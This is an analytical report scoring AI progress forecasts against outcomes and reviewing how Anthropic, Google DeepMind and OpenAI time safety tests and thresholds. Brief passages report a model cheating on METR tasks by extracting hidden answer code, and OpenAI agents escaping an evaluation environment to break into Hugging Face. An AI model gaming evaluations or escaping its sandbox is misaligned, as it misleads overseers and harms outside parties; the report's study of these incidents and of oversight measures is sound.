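| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The comparison between the columns is the most useful part for safety planning. Experts expect cybercrime losses, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to more than double even if AI progress is slow, so better defences against fraud and hacking are worth paying for in any scenario. The risk of catastrophe depends much more on the pace of progress, and over the longer periods it rises about fivefold with faster progress. Forecasters on both sides said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead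 to protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale.

The panel considered smaller disasters likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

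The forecasts also show how much risk planners can miss by considering only moderate progress. Suppose the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in the moderate scenario is between the slow scenario's 2% and the rapid one's 10%. With the economists' probabilities for the three scenarios, the total risk is then between 3.1% and 6.9%. The rapid scenario has only a 14% chance but contributes 1.4 percentage points, which is between a fifth and almost half of the total. This estimate is rough because it combines medians and averages from different groups. But it gives a safety team a reason to prepare for rapid progress even if the team agrees with the economists that it is unlikely.

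Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, which Bouchard cites, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in per cent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. Specialists' answers also vary with wording. In a large survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. The ratio between LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts is probably more reliable than either number, since any effect of the wording should push both in the same direction. But the ratio could still be too high if people thought a scenario named "rapid" should get a noticeably larger answer.

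A survey without separate scenarios can't provide such a ratio. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about harm "under current trajectories", and they judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Each expert had to decide what the current trajectory was. One may have assumed moderate progress and another rapid progress, so their answers can't be used to estimate how much of the danger would remain if AI progress slowed.

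## Scoring moderate scenarios against what happened

Enough time has passed to check some of the expectations recorded in surveys. Scenarios are harder to score than forecasts because a statement such as "AI systems can perform many professional tasks" has no set threshold for counting as true.

The scorer therefore starts by picking out items that someone can measure, such as a test score or a company's revenue, and writes down a value and a date for each. The scorer also has to decide whether an item refers to AI systems on sale or to those that developers are still testing, which can be months ahead. The result for each item is a pace ratio:

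pace ratio = time the scenario allowed for reaching the observed value / time it actually took

If a scenario allows 12 months for a result that arrives in 8, the ratio of expected to actual time is 1.5. On an exponential path, this equals the number of doublings that happened divided by the number expected.

Capability and adoption need separate ratios. Suppose AI improves twice as fast as in a scenario, but firms adopt it half as fast. Averaging the two ratios gives 1.25, which would put the world slightly ahead of schedule and hide how far each trend is from the scenario.

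### The OECD paths in May 2026

The curves for the 80% time horizon are the easiest part of the OECD scenarios to score, although Hobbs and colleagues call them illustrative. All four curves start at 26 minutes, GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Path | 80% horizon in early May 2026 | When the path reaches 3 hours 6 minutes |
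|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 52 minutes | Never |
| Progress Slows | 62 minutes | About October 2027 |
| Progress Continues | 63 minutes | April 2027 |
| Progress Accelerates | 64 minutes | February 2027 |

"Progress Continues" allowed 20 months for a result that took nine, so its pace ratio is 2.2. Even "Progress Accelerates" was nine months late.

A change in the test explains only a little of the gap. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, removing 15 and revising another 53. GPT-5's 80% horizon on the new set is 32 minutes. If "Progress Continues" starts from that figure, it reaches 78 minutes in May 2026, and the pace ratio is 2.0.

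Measurement error matters more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours for Mythos Preview. If GPT-5's 32 minutes is exact, the ratio is between 1.2 and 2.8. The score also depends heavily on one model. The best earlier result was 90 minutes, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, which gives a ratio of roughly 1.6. The OECD's path was already too slow by then, but Mythos Preview made the gap look much larger.

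This comparison does not favour the OECD's accelerating rule over its constant one, because their projections for May were only a minute apart. The more likely mistake is the seven-month doubling time that all the growing curves share. With METR's newer estimate of about 129 days, constant growth from 32 minutes reaches 2 hours 20 minutes by May, well inside the confidence interval. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, before METR revised its tasks. A planner who still wants to use "Progress Continues" could therefore keep the curve's shape and replace the doubling time.

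METR's attempt to measure the next major model was much less informative. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure. The table gives the 50% horizon under three ways of scoring the same runs and compares each with about 10 hours, the horizon that constant growth from GPT-5's result on the new tasks would have reached by June.

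| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 1.1 |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 2.9 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Over 4 |

Depending on which of the three figures is used, GPT-5.6 Sol could be almost exactly on the OECD's path or several times ahead of it. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. METR gave no 80% figure, so the May measurement is still the latest one from the same test that can be compared with the OECD's curves. METR's November results used far longer tasks and can't be placed on these curves without a score for GPT-5 on those tasks.

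The task suite was already becoming less reliable before that. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Small choices in the analysis now matter too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. With a seven-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals more than two months of progress.

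METR's study of Anthropic offers a check that doesn't rely on time horizons. It found an acceleration that Bot Mutiny translates into roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. This is similar to the ratio of about 2 for the OECD's path, although progress in METR's comparison period was already faster than the OECD assumed. Even the lower estimate for all developers combined makes it unlikely that the time-horizon result is purely a quirk of METR's tasks.

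### A fast scenario that events did not keep up with

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most scenarios because the AI Futures Project filled it with numerical predictions for specific dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

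The items behind that average differ widely:

| Item | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

Over short periods, a delay of a few months can produce a very low pace ratio. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had its valuation rising to $500 billion in two months, but the rise took six. That gives a pace ratio of one third, although the delay was only four months.

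Progress in coding time horizons has two scores because the graph that the forecasters originally published contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model that matched the scenario's speed. The estimated boost that AI gives to AI research was behind schedule mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the boost in early 2025. Neither the change of baseline nor the lower estimate had anything to do with how fast AI improved during the year.

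The overall figure also depends on how the grader averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, so that several similar predictions wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered the lower figures a better guide. They graded the scenario's descriptive predictions separately, without a ratio. Most of these were on schedule, such as coding agents that take instructions and make substantial changes on their own.

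A ratio below 1 delays the scenario's later events. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and their model put the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They made that estimate in February, before METR's findings at Anthropic led their group to shorten its forecasts.

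Events have therefore moved faster than the OECD's middle path and more slowly than *AI 2027*. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, since one comes from a single test and the other from a set of measures that includes revenue and valuations. On time horizons alone, the corrected *AI 2027* path was about right through 2025, while the OECD's seven-month trend was too slow.

### Forecasters who were too slow

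Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, as the OECD's middle path did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compares predictions with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The table combines Todd's comparisons with LEAP's first forecasts, which Murphy and colleagues reported.

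| Item | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026. LEAP experts: 75% by 2030. Public: 50% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026, well above the average in every group | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours in April 2026 |
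| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest errors were on the two tests. Scores on FrontierMath passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 about four years early, and only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by then. The revenue forecast was much closer. Superforecasters were five months late on a figure that was growing very quickly. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts the leading companies' revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026.

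The last row probably shouldn't count as another underestimate, because the forecasters were given a baseline that was too low. When LEAP's members answered, the survey told them that generative AI assisted with 2% of work hours, a figure researchers later revised to 4.1%. Anyone who predicted 4% expected AI use to double, but it rose by about 40%, so the forecasts were too low for the level of use and too high for its growth.

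Leaders of AI companies were the main group to err in the other direction. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. That is a pace ratio of between one third and 1, which includes the grade for *AI 2027*. This judgement is looser than the others because the leaders rarely gave probabilities or defined a test, and Todd chose which statements to count.

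Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but two of Todd's five formal forecasts were far too slow. The other three were within Todd's ranges, though one of them, $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend then continued. Todd also misread how test scores grow. When scores are low and growth is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

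Moderate scenarios are prone to the first of these errors. A scenario set halfway between two trends is wrong about the speed from the first day if one of those trends has already ended, even though choosing the midpoint feels cautious.

### What the expert panel expected and how it changed its mind

LEAP's most striking miss is in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved one of the seven. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside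 force. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

A 60% forecast of something that then happens is not a bad forecast, but the timing was surprising. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 7% by September 2026. Todd gave that same probability for the end of 2027, more than a year later. Other forecasts were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

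The panel's forecasts for time horizons went out of date even faster. LEAP's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, when METR's best published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

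Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling time of about seven months. The median expert's answer therefore matches the long-run trend, which is also the assumption in "Progress Continues". The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, which requires progress to slow considerably. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours by early 2027. Superforecasters, who had been more cautious than experts in 2025, now expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028.

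The panel raised its general expectations only slightly. In the first and eighth rounds, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

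Small changes to a forecast about 2040 may be reasonable. A forecaster who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity doesn't need to change that view because AI reached a test score earlier than expected. The round also closed four months before the result on fluid flow, so it can't show how the panel reacted to the events of autumn 2026.

### The "moderate" world of 2030, item by item

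The Forecasting Research Institute will ask its panel in December 2030 to choose the scenario that best matches what happened. Four years before then, readers can already compare parts of the moderate scenario with existing AI, using the survey's strict standard for reliability and cost.

In the moderate scenario, AI completes almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person up to five days. METR's curve for Mythos Preview gives about a 65% chance of success on an eight-hour task and 34% on a 40-hour one. The 65% is already above the slow scenario, in which AI does about half of the eight-hour jobs. The 34% is far below "almost all", and it extrapolates beyond METR's longest tasks. If "almost all" means nine in ten, meeting the moderate standard would take about five more doublings of the 50% horizon. That would happen in early 2028 if the horizon doubles every 129 days,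 or in spring 2029 if it doubles every seven months, and both are earlier than the scenario's date.

The Remote Labor Index is a tougher test, since it gives AI real paid projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The projects include design, architecture and video as well as software, so the index doesn't directly measure performance on the scenario's programming jobs. But like METR's curve, the 41.3% score indicates that AI is well short of "almost all", and the rise from 2.5% within 13 months is hard to reconcile with slow progress.

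**Research.** In the moderate scenario, autonomous laboratories rapidly improve technologies such as solar cells and fusion components with the help of human assistants. This prediction is still open. In pure mathematics, AI has arguably gone beyond anything the scenario describes. But mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, so the results of autumn 2026 are little evidence of how soon AI will run experiments on materials, where each test takes time and equipment.

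In the moderate scenario, a household robot can make coffee and load the dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people. No company has publicly shown a robot that does this in unfamiliar homes at that speed. Forecasters on Metaculus had predicted a reliable household robot in mid-2032. If they are right, this part of the scenario would arrive late even if the rest arrived early.

The scenario requires self-driving taxis that can go anywhere a person can drive. Commercial services such as Waymo's carry passengers without a driver, but only within set areas of particular cities. LEAP's median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. That forecast could come true even if the taxis still can't go everywhere a person can drive, because a few large cities account for many of the trips.

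If progress continues like this, the scenario will be too slow on software and too fast on robots. Panel members who agree on every fact could then still choose different scenarios in 2030. The institute could reduce this problem by also asking them to judge each item.

### How much weight the scores can bear

One reply is that people score AI on the tests where it does best. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how much of the public argument rests on a single benchmark of software tasks. FrontierMath and competitive programming have the same bias, since a computer can mark the answers and developers can train on similar problems. This is a serious objection to treating the scores as a measure of AI in general, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong, because forecasters knew which tests they were predicting. AI also did worse than forecast on SWE-bench Verified,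 where participants in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025 and the best system reached 81%. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability in April 2026 and found that progress had accelerated on three.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same increase. Pace ratios partly avoid this problem by measuring in months. If a scenario gives a value for every date, the scorer only has to look up when the scenario reaches the observed value, and any consistent scale gives the same date.

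A forecast with only a start and an end value is also hard to score before its end date. LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030, and the share rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% about a year later. Adoption is running at about 125% of the expected pace if the forecast is read as steady exponential growth, but 65% if it is read as a straight line. The experts weren't asked which path they expected. Forecasts with values for several dates would fix this.

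The record is also short. It covers the nine months from GPT-5 to METR's May result, and progress comes in jumps as new models are released. If the best 80% horizon didn't improve until April 2027, "Progress Continues" would be exactly right for that month. The many misses in Todd's table are also not fully independent. Most forecasters expected the older, slower trend to continue, and that one mistake would have made their forecasts too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. There is good evidence that the seven-month trend was too slow for 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that the faster pace will continue to 2030.

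Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. We can't yet use these figures to tell the scenarios apart, though someone who judged AI by them alone could conclude that progress had been slow. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues implied that moderate progress would add only about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth before 2030, compared with slow progress. Growth ordinarily varies by more than that from one year to the next. Many forecasters whose FrontierMath predictions were years too late have so far still been correct about GDP.

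## How developers use scenarios to plan safety measures

If an AI developer underestimates the pace of progress, one of its models may become dangerous before the developer has tested it or prepared safeguards. Yet few safety plans name a scenario, so readers mostly have to infer the assumed pace from how often a developer tests its models, how far below a danger threshold it begins to act, and what it has promised to do if progress speeds up.

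### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind states its assumptions more explicitly than most developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, is based on five.

| Assumption | What the plan can do or leave out as a result |
|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: developers keep building the most capable AI with today's broad methods | Concentrate on systems trained much like present ones, and leave out entirely different designs |
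| AI does not stop improving at the human level | Include ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them |
| Timelines are uncertain, and very powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to existing training methods |
| AI may accelerate progress by doing research | Give AI a share of the safety work |
| Capabilities improve roughly continuously as inputs grow | Test safeguards on each generation of models, and leave out protection against arbitrarily capable AI |

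Google DeepMind's assumptions are compatible with both the continued and the accelerating progress scenarios in the OECD's set, and it does not choose between them. The assumptions mainly exclude a sudden jump.

Assuming that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly makes the plan much easier to carry out. If capabilities grow in small steps, a safety team can try a safeguard on one model, see where it fails and fix it before a far more capable model exists. Google DeepMind still wants to plan ahead to some extent, and to leave wider safety margins when improvements are harder to predict.

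The continuity assumption is compatible with the one about acceleration because Google DeepMind defines continuity relative to computing power, research effort and data, not time. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured implies that a fourfold increase in effective compute makes the time horizon about 1.9 times as long. That step would be the same size whether the increase took six months or six weeks, but a safety team that needs three months to study each step would keep up only in the first case. For this reason, Google DeepMind expects to need considerable help from AI with planning and monitoring.

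### Test intervals and safety margins

A developer doesn't know exactly how capable its newest models are between rounds of tests, so it needs to leave a margin by adding safeguards while its models are still some way below the level it considers dangerous. Under the constant-growth formula, capability multiplies by 2^(t/d) between tests, where t is the time between tests and d is the doubling time.

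If a developer tests its models every six months and the time horizon of its best model doubles every seven, the horizon grows 1.8-fold between tests. A horizon of 10 hours at one test could reach 18 hours by the next. If the horizon doubles every three months, it grows fourfold and could reach 40 hours. A developer that considered a 20-hour horizon dangerous would still have time to act in the first case, but in the second its models would have crossed that threshold halfway between the tests.

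| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Longest test interval with a twofold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 7 months |
| 131 days | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.3 months |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 3 months |

Real margins have to be larger, because the formula assumes smooth progress and exact measurement. The longest 80% time horizon METR had measured roughly doubled between February and May 2026, a bigger increase than even a 131-day doubling time would predict. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview was more than twice the central estimate. Allowing for an error of that size would raise the first margin in the example from 1.8-fold to about fourfold.

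Developers used to publish fixed intervals for testing their models. The first version of Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Anthropic also aimed for its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. This buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during the tests. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

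A buffer lasts for less time when effective compute grows faster. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes nearly five months and a sixfold increase takes six. If growth sped up to 1,000-fold a year, which is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same increases would take about two and a half months and three months. A test triggered by compute growth therefore comes sooner when progress accelerates, unlike a test scheduled by date.

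In October 2024, Anthropic extended its calendar interval for testing from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The company also dropped the sixfold buffer. Its log of policy updates gives two reasons: the tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish such a buffer, and existing techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. This reasoning is close to Google DeepMind's continuity assumption, although Anthropic didn't present it as a scenario.

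Anthropic then replaced the number with a judgement about whether a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for it to be released under existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument about misaligned AI.

The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has neither a fixed test interval nor a numerical buffer. Anthropic instead publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so just before a new report appears, the information in the last one may be seven months old. In that time, capability would double at the slowest pace in the table and grow fivefold at the fastest. Anthropic shortens this delay by also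 publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

Anthropic does not say what pace of progress the three-to-six-month schedule assumes. But it wants the reports to stay "applicable over several months", which suggests it expects the risks to change only moderately in that time, or at least expects the extra analyses to catch any larger changes.

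Google DeepMind has moved towards earlier warnings. Its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* provided for alert thresholds below the critical capability levels, and for more frequent tests or different thresholds if progress outpaced the margin between the two. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels", which are meant to capture significant risks that appear below the critical levels. According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level triggers an assessment and safeguards proportionate to the risk. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it applies some safeguards as part of normal development, before models reach critical levels. Both practices start work on safeguards earlier, so the plan depends less on correctly guessing the pace of progress.

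### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A margin calculated for one pace becomes too small when the pace increases, so a developer also needs a trigger for acceleration. Anthropic's policy contains one for AI that automates AI research. The company considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
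- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second case requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this rate with what it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

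Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. For the time horizon, twice the rate would mean half the doubling time, for example three and a half months instead of seven. The time horizon would then grow 3.3-fold between tests six months apart, instead of 1.8-fold.

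The result depends on the baseline. In early 2026 Anthropic's policy still referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The policy now uses the fastest sustained progress as the comparison, which can be much stricter. If Anthropic took the faster pace METR has measured since 2023 as the baseline, the doubling time would have to fall from 131 days to about 66.

Anthropic has also had to define acceleration. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI contributes a great deal but overall progress stays constant or slows. In those cases, AI might only be making up for ideas getting harder to find, so Anthropic would have less reason to expect runaway progress. By this definition, a moderate scenario can include AI that does much of the research, as long as the pace of progress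 holds steady. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set its most severe self-improvement threshold well above the doubling that triggers Anthropic's measures. The threshold would be met if developing a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months, or if an AI research scientist were better than any human one.

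### Met on expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the 10 November version, Anthropic says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

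The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the trend across models. Anthropic called its assessment of the model uncertain.

The policy rightly allows for expectations, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have done the work and trained the model. A company that waits for clear evidence may therefore put safeguards in place one model generation late. The history of this threshold illustrates the delay. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined the unredacted version and, as Zinner reports, calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*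 (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Expectations are harder for outsiders to check, though. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, when it expects it or how likely it thinks that is, so nobody outside the company can score the forecast later. METR says the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing included forecasts for future models.

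Anthropic had already handled a similar uncertainty differently. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy would have required only if the model had crossed the threshold. When the evidence is ambiguous and a safety measure takes fairly little effort, a developer can avoid much of the argument about whether a model has crossed a threshold by acting as if it has.

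### What follows from the threshold

The measures that Anthropic attaches to the threshold are mostly about security and oversight:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI;
- systematic assessments of how its models behave, including studies of their internal workings;
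- internal attempts to break its safeguards that work better than those of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses;
- risk reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

Some of this work was finished or under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal for internal attempts to break safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. It built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those of outside participants who had been testing Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards since April. Preparing measures before they are triggered makes sense if developers may recognise the trigger late.

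None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down, but its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed attackers nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use its AI to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone, because less careful developers might then determine the pace of AI development.

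The policy does use explicit scenarios to decide when the company would delay, but they describe competitors and not the pace of progress.

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
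| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Rapid progress alone therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause, although the company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. The first two scenarios also require strong evidence about other companies' models or safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

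### Gradual progress at OpenAI

OpenAI bases its approach to safety on the view that AI progress is gradual. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers can therefore release each system, learn from how people use and misuse it, and make the next one safer, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. If artificial general intelligence instead arrived in a single leap, developers could only rehearse for that moment and treat existing systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

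OpenAI does not tie this approach to any scenario or doubling time. It seems to require that lessons from one system still apply to the next and that there is time to act on them. Both conditions could hold under continued progress as the OECD defines it, but a strong acceleration would make at least the second less likely to hold.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI observed that daily life had changed little when computers learned to hold a conversation. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Its proof about the equations of fluid flow came in September 2026, more than a year ahead of the 2028 date.

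A different weakness became clear in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lessons from the public's use of earlier models were of limited help because the harm came from the company's own testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited this incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, one of the company's upcoming models, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It described new safeguards that would guide the pace of development.

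Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in. It also quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who doubted that any lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". By then OpenAI had begun to treat its own pace as a choice as well as something to forecast.

### The proposal to limit capability

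Nearly three months later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers make such decisions by common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

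A rule of this kind needs no forecast of AI progress. Under moderate progress developers reach the limit later, and under rapid progress sooner, but either way they have to wait for the safeguards. What it does need is a reliable measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A developer gives the model text that it kept out of training, and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms:

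loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

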